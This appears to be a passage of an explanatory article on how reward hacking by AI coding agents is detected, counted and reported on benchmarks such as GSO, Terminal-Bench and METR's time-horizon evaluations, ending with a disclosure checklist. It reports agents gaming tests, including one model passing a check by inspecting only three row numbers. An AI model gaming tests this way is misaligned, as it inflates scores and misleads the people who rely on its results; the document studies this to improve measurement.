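The detector labeled 30% of the average model's attempts as reward hacks, including attempts that failed the correctness tests. Hacks that passed those tests made up 18% of attempts on average, and up to 30% for reasoning models such as o3. Under the benchmark's full standard, which also requires the 95% speedup, the hack rate was only 1% to 5%. The 30% average describes how often agents tried to game the task, while the 1% to 5% rate is more relevant to how much hacking inflated the benchmark's scores.

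Even those few hacks affected the rankings. GSO now publishes a second score that penalizes detected hacks, and switching to it moved o3 from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. When scores are close together, a few labels can change a model's rank, so the detector's errors can affect the leaderboard even when the hack rate is low.

Some of its labels also depend on how the rubric separates hacks from heuristics. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped up a check for whether a list of row numbers was consecutive by looking at only three of them. The code returned the wrong rows for some lists, but the tests didn't include any of those lists. Shetty and Jain count this as a hack, but under EvilGenie's rubric it might be only a heuristic.

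### When confirmed cases multiply

The 2026 study *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* reported about three times as many confirmed hacks as earlier estimates. A count can grow this much when investigators read more transcripts, use a more sensitive judge or adopt a broader definition, even if agents aren't hacking more.

The team behind that study contributed most of the transcripts in Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 Terminal-Bench runs for testing judges. Of these runs, 469 are labeled as cheating introduced by the harness, the software around the model, for example by supplying information about the solution. Another 373 are labeled as reward hacking by the agent itself. Only the latter is evidence of what the model does on its own, so a combined count can't serve as a model's hacking rate.

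With the harness cases excluded, a judge using GPT-5.4-mini caught 366 of the 370 reward hacks in this set and wrongly flagged 2 of the 158 other runs. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 99.5%.

That precision wouldn't carry over to ordinary transcripts, because 70% of these runs were hacks. Suppose the judge had the same error rates on 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 were hacks. It would catch 198 hacks and raise about 124 false alarms, so only 61% of its flags would be right. The false positive rate is based on just two mistakes, so allowing for chance, the precision could be anywhere from about 31% to 93%. An evaluator who saw only the 99.5% precision might decide that nobody needed to review the flags.

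### How labels change other measurements

Labels of reward hacks also affect estimates of what a model can do. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR changed the 14 confirmed hacks from successes to failures. These hacks were only about 4% of the runs, but the change lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

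The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR explains that discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the agent would have failed without cheating, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding the attempt assumes that the agent would have succeeded about as often as it did in its honest attempts, which may be wrong if agents tend to cheat when a task is too hard for them.

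All three estimates use METR's labels but treat them differently, so the range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours doesn't measure disagreement between labelers. A different labeler could add to the uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six cheating attempts that pass the tests. The table gives its success rate if the labeler finds all six cheating attempts or only three.

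| Treatment of labeled cheating | Labeler finds all six | Labeler finds three |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | 50% |
| Discard | 50% | 71% |
| Count as successes | 80% | 80% |

Missing half of the cheating raises the success rate from 20% to 50% under METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, missing it makes no difference, because the evaluator accepts the test results whatever the label. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours is therefore much more sensitive to missed cheating than its estimate of more than 270 hours. The size of this effect is unknown because METR hasn't published time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol based on a second labeler's verdicts.

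### What a report needs to disclose

A reader can interpret a published hacking rate only by knowing what the labelers counted and how the evaluator turned their labels into a number. Fiedler proposes a checklist for reporting judge-based results, and much of it applies here. Adapted to reward hacking, a report should include:

- **The definition and the denominator.** The report should publish the rubric and the task instructions, and specify whether the rate covers all runs or only those that passed.
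- **The labeling procedure.** This includes the judge's exact version, its prompt, what it saw of each transcript, the number of verdicts, the cutoff and the rule for combining them.
- **The human review.** The report should give the number of transcripts flagged, reviewed and confirmed. It should also say how many unflagged transcripts people read, how they chose them and how many hacks they found.
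- **The judge's error rates.** Sensitivity and specificity need the counts behind them and a description of the labeled examples. A comparison of agents needs separate figures for each agent.
- **The type of estimate.** A raw flagged rate, a count of confirmed hacks and a corrected rate can differ several-fold. The report should name the one it uses and give an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's errors as well as the choice of runs.
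- **The effect on other results.** If the labels change a benchmark score or time horizon, the report should give the result under each reasonable treatment.

Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders label them again. When developers can't publish them, for example because a benchmark is private, CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset or at least describing how the review worked.

Many current reports would be improved most by adding a human review of a random sample of unflagged transcripts. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives the number of runs, flags and confirmed hacks. If people had also read a random 100 of the 358 unflagged runs, readers could have estimated how many hacks the judge missed on this model without relying on the judge's performance on other models.
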